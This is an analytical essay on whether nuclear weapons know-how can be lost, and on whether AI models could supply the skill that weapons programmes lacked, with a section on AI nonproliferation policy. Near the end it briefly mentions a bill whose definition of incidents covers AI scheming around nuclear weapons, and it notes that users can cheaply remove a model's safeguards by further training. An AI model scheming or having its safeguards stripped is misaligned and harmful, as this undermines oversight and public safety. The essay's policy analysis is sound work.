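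Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, mostly agrees with Kemp but points out that Kemp does not want to abolish controls. The controls force a country to develop its own machines and spend time finding out why they fail, and can keep it from building high-performance ones. Jenkins and Kemp both conclude that governments should pay more attention to why countries want the bomb.

Kemp also concedes that one hard part remains. "States must know how to run a research and development program," he told MIT News. He accepts that domestic political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and he expects such institutions to remain a barrier for a few countries. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer argue something close to this, and disagree with Kemp mainly about how many countries have the problem.

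Kemp's lecture also contains perhaps the best evidence that specialised know-how matters. Japan built a large centrifuge plant, and almost all of its capacity eventually broke down. Brazil has had similar trouble. Kemp says it is possible to make a centrifuge work without knowing how to make it last, and that Japanese engineers have not worked out how to make theirs last. Neither a meddling dictator nor a weak state can explain the failure in Japan. The missing knowledge might be tacit, or other manufacturers might have it and keep it secret. In either case, it matters much more to a company selling reactor fuel for decades than to a government that wants a few bombs.

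### Which states, and at which stage

A shortage of know-how seems to matter least in designing a weapon on paper. A few good physicists could do that in the 1960s, and far more information has become public since. Know-how matters more in producing fissile material, where a plant has to run reliably for months or years and small mistakes have serious consequences. Turning a design and fissile material into a working weapon falls somewhere in between. Pakistan reportedly took years to do this, even with a tested design, and Iraq's crash programme stalled at this stage, but both cases are too poorly documented to show how much of the delay came from missing skills.

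The effect of missing know-how varies more between countries than between stages of a programme. Libya could do almost nothing with what it had bought. Iraq could make progress, but so slowly and expensively that other events intervened before it could finish. For a well-organised industrial country, missing know-how probably adds a few years of work, and perhaps less if the country has already built a civilian enrichment plant.

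Fortunately, several of the governments that wanted the bomb most were bad at organising the work. Chase concludes that the countries most likely to succeed quickly today are American allies such as South Korea and Japan. Their inexperience with nuclear weapons would not delay them for long, so whether they build the bomb depends almost entirely on whether they continue to feel safe without it.

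## Can nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Most writers on nuclear weapons assume that nobody can uninvent them. A group of prominent American scholars, whom MacKenzie and Spinardi quote, compared the discovery of the bomb to that of fire and wrote that "it cannot be undone". If they are right, a treaty could get rid of the weapons but not the knowledge, and any country that disarmed could rebuild them from its old plans.

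MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented, because designing and producing them takes tacit as well as explicit knowledge, and tacit knowledge decays if nobody uses it. If every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough (they suggest two generations), everyone with the skill would be dead or retired. Documents, diagrams and perhaps a few old weapons would survive, but they would not be enough to copy from. Anybody who wanted the bomb would in a sense have to invent it again, which need not be easier than it was the first time.

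Their example of a lost skill that came back is stone toolmaking. Some archaeologists believe they have rediscovered by experiment how people chipped flint in the Palaeolithic, but it is hard to know whether the technique is the same.

The claim that unused skills die out is hard to dispute. The premise that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge is stronger for a superpower's advanced warheads than for a country's first bomb. The most demanding condition is the pause in weapons work, which has to be worldwide because the staff of a single working laboratory could teach everyone else. MacKenzie and Spinardi don't claim that such a pause is likely or desirable.

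### Why the second time would be easier

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their argument in three ways. First, people would still know that the bomb is possible. During the war, British and American physicists were confident, even overconfident, that they could build one, but their French, German and Soviet colleagues were less sure. Until 1945, neither the German nor the Soviet government thought a bomb feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union turned its modest research effort into a crash programme, though fear of the United States was also a reason. Britain's 1952 test weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb, and China's 1964 test did the same for developing countries.

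The knowledge that nuclear weapons can be built fits into one sentence, so a pause in weapons development would not erase it. It seems to help countries most in deciding to start a program and to continue after failures. It helps less with the practical work, since most countries that built the bomb after 1945 took longer than the Americans had.

Second, other industries would preserve some of the skills. Reactor engineers work with many of the same materials, and makers of conventional weapons employ specialists in explosives. South Africa's foreign partners in nuclear power made its nuclear engineers more competent, though they did not directly help its weapons programme. If nuclear weapons were abandoned but nuclear power was kept, much less knowledge would therefore be lost than MacKenzie and Spinardi's basic argument suggests.

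Third, there may be cruder routes to a bomb. Every well-documented programme since 1945 built its first bomb as a step towards a better arsenal, so it may have done far more work than a crude weapon requires. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone who obtained fissile material could make a crude bomb. Edward Teller called the idea a myth, and Taylor later put his name to a joint assessment that gave more weight to the difficulties. Nobody is known to have tried, so MacKenzie and Spinardi leave the question open.

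With these qualifications, uninvention amounts to delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and may add some stability. After a long pause, even a country with detailed records would need considerable effort to rebuild an arsenal. If it also had to produce new fissile material, foreign intelligence agencies might well find out before it finished.

If inspectors and intelligence agencies have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering a secret programme, they have about a 26 percent chance of catching one that takes six months and about a 71 percent chance of catching one that takes two years. By slowing a programme down, lost skill could therefore make cheating much riskier, though not impossible. The extra time is useful only if other governments act on what they discover, and they failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb despite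 years of warning.

### What happened when testing stopped

MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought that the existing nuclear powers might lose much of their tacit knowledge by accident. Something like this happened briefly between 1958 and 1961, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing. Veterans of the American laboratories recalled that staff came to rely on and trust computer programs more, especially as some senior people left. One said that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After the pause, a test showed that designers had severely underestimated how ageing affected their weapons, which raised doubts about much of the arsenal.

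The laboratories kept their records and facilities during the testing moratorium, and the United States resumed testing in September 1961, within about two weeks of the Soviet Union. If the veterans are right, the older designers' distrust of their own calculations had weakened. But the mistake about ageing may have come from ordinary ignorance, in which case a designer with perfect judgment could have made it too.

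The United States has not held a nuclear test since September 1992. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, the directors of the weapons laboratories accepted this after one of them said they could keep the arsenal reliable with the same resources as before. The result was the Stockpile Stewardship programme, which uses simulations and laboratory experiments to check ageing weapons. It cost $4.5 billion a year at first and later more than $8 billion.

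The government also wanted to be able to resume nuclear testing. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes a 1993 presidential directive that required the laboratories to be ready to test within two to three years of an order. The laboratories assigned staff to the Nevada test site, ran exercises and kept a list of retirees they could call. But a 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. The test teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded, and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, wrote that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

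The country therefore lost both skills and facilities. Its records were already patchy. In a Los Alamos National Laboratory magazine issue on preserving knowledge (2026), former test director Ron Cosimi says knowledge used to go "from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone". A physicist who was 30 at the last test would be 64 today.

How long a new nuclear test would take to prepare depends on its purpose. In 2017 the Department of Energy planned on six to ten months for a simple test with some of the usual rules waived, and five years for a test to develop a new capability. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing, but an official memo from February 2026 listed the next steps as undecided, according to *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026).

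Design skill has lasted better, because people still practise it. Los Alamos is developing the W93, which it describes as the first new American warhead in nearly thirty years. One of its physicists says that newcomers to weapons design take five to ten years to become truly productive. MacKenzie and Spinardi heard similar estimates in the late 1980s. The laboratory runs a three-year course for 10 to 15 students at a time, and has recorded more than 100 videos of experienced staff, many of whom are close to retirement.

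It is harder to know whether the new designers' judgment is as good as their predecessors', because nobody has checked it with a nuclear explosion. When Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff in 1993, one of them worried that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons". Similarly, a country that rearmed after a long pause might build what it believed was a bomb, but neither the country nor its enemies could be sure that the weapon worked.

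### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some American warheads. Around 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the arsenal, needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the NNSA had "lost knowledge" of how to make it. The agency had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. It had also dismantled the production facilities, apart from a small pilot plant. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

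In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. It said it had closed the plant and then had to create a new production line from scratch, and conceded that the retirements had made this harder. By then it was making Fogbank again, and called the new material "as good as, if not better than" the original.

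GAO's findings partly support the agency but also reflect badly on it. The new plant opened about a year late because of an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and GAO notes that the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. The agency had also underused the pilot plant and put off work on a substitute because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concluded that poor planning and management mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. The problems cost $69 million, but only $22 million of that went on fixing Fogbank production. The rest paid for the substitute and for keeping an assembly plant on standby.

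Skills, records and facilities were all missing in this case, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the delay. Some of the missing knowledge was probably never available to write down. Los Alamos staff later reported that the original workers had not known about one feature of their process that turned out to matter, so better records would not have included it.

The United States solved the problem within a few years, which counts against a strong version of the uninvention argument. But the country had a large budget, a pilot plant and warheads that still contained the original material. A country that had disarmed completely decades earlier might have none of these.

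### Plutonium cores

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado mass-produced pits, the plutonium cores of American warheads, until it closed in 1989. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, reports that Los Alamos made 31 pits for one type of warhead between 2007 and 2011. Under a plan adopted in 2018, Los Alamos is to make 30 pits a year and a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina another 50. GAO reported in January 2023 that the plan was probably the NNSA's largest investment in weapons production infrastructure so far.

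Los Alamos has started making pits, but the larger plant at Savannah River is years away. In April 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" production (Salem, 2026, in *EnergySec*). By August the laboratory was aiming for 100 pits by December 2028 (Salem, 2026, in *Williams*). The NNSA expects to complete Savannah River between late 2031 and mid-2035. In October it set a baseline cost of $23.5 billion for the main building alone (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*, 2026).

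Lost know-how seems to be a small part of this delay, and what the country lost in 1989 was mainly a factory. Rocky Flats had documented its processes in detail, and Los Alamos uses those records today. By 2011, Los Alamos staff had also shown that they could make pits. The delays GAO describes come from competing priorities, trouble buying equipment for handling radioactive material, and late or inadequate designs from the contractor at Savannah River.

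It also had little reason to hurry. In March 2026 the JASON group, an independent panel of scientists that advises the government, found that existing pits were ageing slowly and that the changes did not cast doubt on their current performance. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that the NNSA is cutting corners on safety to solve a problem that doesn't exist. JASON still recommended building up production in case it is needed later.

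Rebuilding a large arsenal could therefore take a long time even if nobody had forgotten anything. But a country that secretly rearmed would probably want a handful of weapons first, and Los Alamos made 31 pits without a new factory. The United States has regained other lost capabilities too. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced in November that the country could again produce another specialised weapons material.

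### Repair and decline

In 2012, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke offered a different account of the laboratories after nuclear testing ended. MacKenzie and Spinardi had described judgment that would gradually be lost as designers retired. Sims and Henke describe people constantly repairing the system that produces weapons knowledge. Ritchie's summary lists three kinds of repair: officials adopted "stockpile stewardship" as a new explanation of what the laboratories were for, the government paid for new equipment, and the laboratories reorganised themselves around modelling and simulation.

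On this account, weapons knowledge needed active maintenance even during the Cold War, and the end of testing did not make its loss inevitable. This seems right about institutions but is less reassuring about skill, because the laboratories could restore their credibility without preserving everything the old designers knew. It also suggests that knowledge would fade faster in a disarmed world, where few governments would spend billions of dollars a year to maintain it.

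Ritchie uses this work to ask how a country could make its disarmament hard to reverse. He treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Disarmament is easiest to reverse when a country has taken its warheads apart but kept the components, factories and staff. It is harder to reverse once the country has given up the means of production, and harder still if it restricts its civilian nuclear industry, which would conflict with the treaty right to peaceful nuclear energy. He doesn't think any process can guarantee permanent disarmament, since a government that puts rearmament above everything else can probably rearm eventually.

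Ritchie describes a weapons complex as a combination of materials, skills, institutions and shared ideas about what the weapons are for. In "weak decline", a country stops using the technology but keeps these elements, so it can put them back together fairly easily. In "strong decline", the elements themselves have decayed or disappeared. The American complex was in weak decline in the 1990s. Senior officials lost interest, experienced staff left, and safety problems closed important plants. Critics called this decline "structural disarmament", and the government eventually spent heavily to reverse it.

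Jonathan Schell proposed in *The Abolition* (1984) that countries could give up their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them, which would deter anyone from cheating. The economist Thomas Schelling replied in 2009 that a dozen countries would then keep plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice, so any serious crisis could start a race to rearm. Both assumed that countries could stay ready to rebuild for decades. Ritchie doubts this, because the United States could not keep even its testing teams ready, despite a presidential directive.

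His evidence is suggestive, but the United States still had thousands of warheads and no urgent need to test. A disarmed country that feared its neighbour would have a much stronger reason to keep its teams together. If readiness decayed everywhere, Schelling's race would be slower and diplomats would have more time, but Schell's deterrent would be weaker. Governments would also have to guess how much skill their rivals had kept.

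### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered the programme shut down. Workers took apart six finished weapons and an incomplete seventh, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk revealed the programme to parliament only in March 1993, after officials had destroyed its technical documents.

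The government disposed of the weapons and the records and closed the plant that had made the fissile material. It kept the highly enriched uranium, under international inspection. It could not erase what its engineers knew, though some of that knowledge has probably been lost over time. An engineer who was 30 when the country joined the treaty would be 65 today.

No South African government has tried to rebuild the bomb, so nobody knows how hard it would be. The uranium would let the country skip what is usually the longest and most expensive part of the work. Disarmament has lasted because later governments have not wanted the weapon, and it would probably have lasted even if every document had survived. Destroying the documents also left inspectors with less to check when they tried to confirm that South Africa had declared everything. Other countries that disarmed would face the same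 choice between making rearmament harder and proving that they had hidden nothing.

### Giving up a technology without forgetting it

Ward Wilson, an American critic of nuclear weapons, thinks the debate about uninvention is about the wrong question. He argues that technologies fall out of use because something better comes along or because they were never very useful, and seldom because people forget them. If that is true of the bomb, as John Mueller's view of its value also implies, abolition does not depend on anyone losing the know-how.

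Ritchie writes that stigma can make a practice very hard to revive. Chemical weapons are a fair test of this claim. Chemists still know how to make them, yet by 2023 the members of the treaty that bans them had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But Syria used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2013, months before it joined the treaty, so widespread abandonment did not prevent every use.

The bomb is a harder case because its value to a country depends on who else has one. A new arsenal may add little to a country's security when nine countries are already armed, but the only country with a bomb in a disarmed world might gain a great deal. The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is mixed evidence of how much a monopoly is worth. It did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, but it alarmed Stalin enough to make the Soviet bomb an urgent priority.

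## Could AI supply the know-how that weapons programmes have lacked?

The argument for uninvention assumes that tacit knowledge exists only in people. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in 1995 that such knowledge was "a major barrier to the encapsulation of human knowledge in artificially intelligent machines". If that is no longer true, a country might get some of the skill it lacks from an AI model instead of from experienced people.

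The remark fitted the AI of its time. Programmers often built "expert systems" by asking specialists for their rules, so a skill the specialists couldn't explain never got into the program. Today's language models learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. Collins used speaking one's native language as an example of a skill that may be impossible to write down, and AI models now write fluently. They can do some practical engineering too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's latest model designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

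The tacit-knowledge barrier remains for skills that have left few examples for an AI model to learn from. Weapons designers exercised their judgment in classified laboratories, and the one who tried to write all of it down in a textbook failed. Skills of hand and eye also leave little trace in text. Even an AI model that has learned a skill may not be able to teach it to a person.

### A race between hiding and finding

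In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that AI may soon replace many of the skilled people a weapons programme needs, and ask whether other countries would still detect a secret programme. They give one score to technologies that help a country build the bomb in secret, including AI advice, 3D printing and computer simulation, and another to technologies that help outsiders detect it, including better satellites and software that spots suspicious trade. Their "Relative Advantage Index" is the first score minus the second. It starts at 20 − 50 = −30, so the detectors are well ahead.

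In their simulation, the proliferation score rises along an S-curve towards a ceiling of 120, which represents physical limits such as the time needed to produce material. They try three speeds, which would double the score every 36, 25 or 7 months if there were no ceiling. The detection score rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. They also try a "moonshot" of larger and earlier upgrades, which add a total of 32 points by year 6.

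The chance of detecting a secret programme depends on the gap between the scores. With the usual upgrades it is about 98 percent when the detectors are 10 points ahead, 55 percent when the scores are level, and 12 percent when the detectors are 10 points behind. It never falls below 10 percent. Allison and Herzog assume that, on average, one government somewhere in the world starts a secret programme every twenty years. In some runs this rate can rise up to fourfold as hiding gets easier, because more governments are tempted.

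The table shows the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| AI progress (doubling time) | Usual upgrades | Moonshot | Usual upgrades, with temptation | Moonshot, with temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (36 months) | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive (25 months) | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative (7 months) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Without temptation, these results depend almost entirely on when the proliferation score overtakes the detection score. With the usual upgrades, that happens after about 6.3, 4.4 and 1.1 years in the three scenarios. From then on, a secret programme has nearly a 90 percent chance of escaping detection, so each further year adds, on average, about 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 undetected programmes. In the slowest scenario, 3.7 years remain, which gives about 0.17 undetected programmes, or a 16 percent chance of at least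 one. The scores and speeds that Allison and Herzog chose determine the crossing dates.

None of the three speeds measures progress in weapons work. The slowest is based on the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite images, the middle one on the doubling of transistor counts and the time between two OpenAI models, and the fastest on the rate at which some AI capabilities have been doubling. But doubling an AI model's programming ability does not make an enrichment plant correspondingly harder to detect.

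Faster AI also helps only the proliferators in the simulation, because the detectors get the same upgrades on the same dates at all three speeds. Allison and Herzog defend this by arguing that detection has tended to improve after crises, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme and the exposure of the Khan network, and that inspection agencies adopt new tools slowly. This is good evidence that detection lags, but it does not show that ten years of very fast AI progress would leave detection no better off than slower progress would. The conclusion that fast AI defeats detection therefore follows largely from the assumptions.

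The moonshot succeeds in the slowest scenario only because the analysis stops after ten years. By the paper's equations, the proliferation score is then about 80 and the detection score 82, and proliferation overtakes detection about four months later unless there are further upgrades. One of the sensitivity results also looks wrong. The paper reports that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but its formula implies a cut of only about 6 percent.

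The rate of secret programmes has more evidence behind it. Allison and Herzog count four that came to light between 1991 and 2024, two of which began before 1991, though nobody can count the programmes that stayed hidden. They had less evidence for the effect of temptation, and say their figures for it rest on "plausibility rather than precedent". They describe the index as an aid to thinking, not a forecast.

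They recommend investing early in detection. If AI progress is very fast, they expect better detectors to achieve less than controls on AI models and efforts to reduce demand for nuclear weapons. The historical record supports reducing demand whether or not the simulation is right.

They also discuss the scholar Montgomery's objection that governments may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. They reply that general-purpose AI is so common that most countries already have people who can use it, and they compare these people to Ukraine's drone racers, who became the core of its military drone operations. But the racers had spent years flying drones, so the example also shows the value of practice.

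### Novices with and without AI

The simulation assumes that AI advice can replace some practical skill. The best tests of this come from biology, where developers and governments worry that AI could help amateurs make dangerous viruses. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Researchers usually learn troubleshooting from experience, so o3 seemed to have acquired some of their tacit knowledge.

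Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups received safety training but no instruction in other laboratory techniques, and the AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

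Three of the tasks made up the core of the process. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of it succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

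Forecasters had expected a larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. They predicted that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 percent of the internet group.

Biologists usually learn to grow cells from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners in the group without AI managed it with no teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Some of what people call tacit knowledge may therefore be hard to put into words but easy to show on video.

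AI helps beginners much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, though it notes an argument that researchers have overstated how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is.

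The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so its results may well understate what beginners could do with current ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a planning exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists to devise a defence against a crop disease. Two of the five teams had an expert on plant diseases and three had generalists. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialist teams' plans from the generalist teams', and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Like the Nth Country Experiment, this was a paper exercise judged by experts.

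Anthropic also found that the model made errors of scale and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge its advice caught these errors more often, and others carried them forward. A programme without experienced staff would have the most to gain from AI advice but would be the least able to tell when it was wrong.

### From biology to the bomb

These results apply only partly to nuclear weapons. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. In a weapons programme, obtaining the material and building the plant are most of the work, and a mistake can set the programme back by months. Publications also cover ordinary laboratory biology much more fully than weapons work, so AI models have had more biology to learn from.

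Other differences suggest that AI could help a weapons programme more than it helped the beginners. A government can hire trained engineers, who would ask better questions and notice more of the errors. It also has years instead of eight weeks, so a small gain at each step could add up.

AI advice can improve a programme's explicit knowledge and help with some troubleshooting, but it doesn't provide fissile material, plants or most of the other things on Dennis's list. Suppose a country needs two years to develop a centrifuge, which is about Kemp's average, and another four to build a plant and run it long enough to produce the fissile material. If AI halves the development time, the programme takes five years instead of six.

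Past failures suggest where AI might have made a difference. An AI tutor could have taught physics to Libyans who wanted to learn it, but nobody came to the lectures the IAEA offered. AI could have helped Iraq's engineers find faults in their machines, though the equipment Iraq bought had not made up for the lack of a well-run team. AI might also have helped rulers who couldn't judge their own experts. Perón, for example, could have asked it for a second opinion on Richter's fusion experiment before announcing its success. But a ruler who punishes people for bad news might still ignore the answer.

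AI would probably help a weapons programme most where the relevant knowledge is scattered across many fields, or where a team would eventually solve the problem by trial and error. If the work depends heavily on skills that nobody has written down, AI models trained mostly on public text have had little chance to learn them. Capable countries weren't missing much, on the other hand, if ordinary physics and engineering are enough. AI could also reduce the number of specialists a secret programme needs, leaving fewer people who might defect, as Chang Hsien-yi did from Taiwan's programme.

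Experienced teams may gain the most from AI. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide and said that AI, supercomputers and 3D printing had helped the agency get from design to flight testing much faster and at lower cost. The NNSA already had experienced staff and facilities, so the announcement is evidence that AI can speed up work at an established weapons complex, but not that AI can replace one.

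### Testing AI models for nuclear risk

A company can't easily test by itself whether its AI model gives away weapons knowledge, because much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic therefore asked the NNSA to test its Claude models. After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level that let the company's staff use it. The staff turned the list into a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported on this work in August 2025.

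In a test on hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. That is encouraging, but a small test cannot rule out false alarms in ordinary use. If 150 of the prompts were harmless, for example, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2 percent. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some about Middle East news, and the company needed a second check to clear them. The announcement reports how well the classifier works but not how much help the NNSA's testers got from the models.

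Anthropic has published much more about other dangers. The September system card has long sections on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks, but no separate section on nuclear weapons. Secrecy could reasonably explain this, since detailed results could show would-be proliferators where an AI model is useful, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how large the risk is. A company's safeguards cover only its own services, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them.

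Testing AI models for nuclear risk is still largely voluntary in the United States. A June 2026 executive order set up classified government assessments of advanced AI models, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes them as assessments of cyber capabilities. In July, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the ATOMIC Act, which would have the Department of Energy's laboratories test advanced AI models for nuclear risks.

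According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the bill would apply to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. They would have to give the laboratories secure access to their models, and the department would report to Congress within a year. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) explains that the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes losing control of nuclear weapons and scheming by an AI system in connection with them, as well as advice to would-be proliferators.

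## Which of the factors that slowed nuclear spread apply to frontier AI?

Lack of know-how was only one of the things that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Fissile material was scarce, the plants that made it were hard to hide, and suppliers often refused to sell equipment. Most governments that could have built the bomb did not want it, in some cases because an ally protected them. A treaty with inspectors and, in time, a norm against having nuclear weapons also slowed their spread.

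In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a nonproliferation policy for AI together with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, developers would guard their weights against theft, and models would have safeguards against misuse. The policy aims only to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The three men rely on deterrence to restrain the superpowers, with each state ready to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the others through AI.

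AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison because AI is useful for almost everything, has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold fissile material, and becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. In *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Klyman and Piliero accept that chips resemble fissile material but think the differences matter more.

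### Chips and uranium

AI Frontiers describes a highly concentrated chip supply chain, even though it considers that chain hard to control. TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia dominates chip design. By comparison, Fuhrmann and Tkach counted 31 countries that had at some point had an enrichment or reprocessing plant by 2012, and Kemp thinks nearly every state could now build basic centrifuges. At present, the best chips are probably easier to withhold than fissile material.

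AI Frontiers has a better argument about the future. Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, smugglers have already taken many Nvidia chips to China, and better algorithms can get more out of each chip. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built highly competitive models even though export controls seem to have limited its computing power.

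Enrichment became more efficient too, as centrifuges replaced plants that had employed thousands of people. But a bomb still needs a minimum amount of fissile material, however efficiently a country produces it. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for the computing power a given AI ability requires.

Chips also matter much more for training a new model than for running a copied one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H200, a powerful chip though not the newest, might do 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, training would take about 2,900 H200s three months, not counting the experiments beforehand.

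Running the model takes only about two operations per weight for each token. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 100 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single H200 GPU. Frontier models can be much larger, which raises the requirements for both training and running them, but the gap between the two remains enormous.

A country that wants to run AI for millions of people, or use thousands of copies as researchers, still needs many chips. In this example, processing 45 trillion tokens would take as much computing as training the model did, and a popular service could process more than that. Chip controls can therefore restrict how much AI a country uses long after it has obtained the weights, but they do little to stop a small group that needs only one copy.

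### Copying the weights

Copying an AI model takes only storage space, whereas a second bomb requires as much fissile material as the first. An ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer a 100-gigabyte model in about 13 minutes. Most of the cost of a frontier model goes into finding the right weights, and anyone who copies them avoids that cost.

Copying also defeats the kind of accounting that the IAEA does. When someone diverts uranium, inspectors can find the shortfall, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, and the developer may never notice.

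Stealing a model's weights is also potentially more useful than stealing a bomb design. The Soviet Union had Klaus Fuchs's description of the American bomb and still needed four years to build a copy. A stolen model is already a finished product, and the thief needs only suitable chips and people able to run it.

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without the weights by using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer of the weaker model sends the stronger one many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. In 2023 researchers at Stanford trained a small open model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The resulting model could follow simple instructions much as the OpenAI model did. It was still a small model, and distillation on this scale cannot pass on everything a large one has learned.

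Distillation is hard to prevent because any useful answer a model gives can also be used to train another model. A company can limit each customer's usage or close suspicious accounts, but someone collecting answers for training may look like any other heavy user. Nuclear power did not create this problem, because a country that bought electricity from its neighbour's reactor learned nothing about how to build one.

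Developers often publish their models' weights, which makes theft and distillation unnecessary. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, writes that independent measures put K3 within one generation of the American frontier. Companies have commercial reasons to do this. Alibaba, for example, gives away its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud business.

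The governments that helped other countries towards the bomb chose whom to help, and according to Kroenig they favoured countries that threatened a shared enemy. An open-weight release is available to everybody, including the developer's rivals and people its government regards as enemies. It is also permanent. Klyman and Piliero point out that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards with a little more training.

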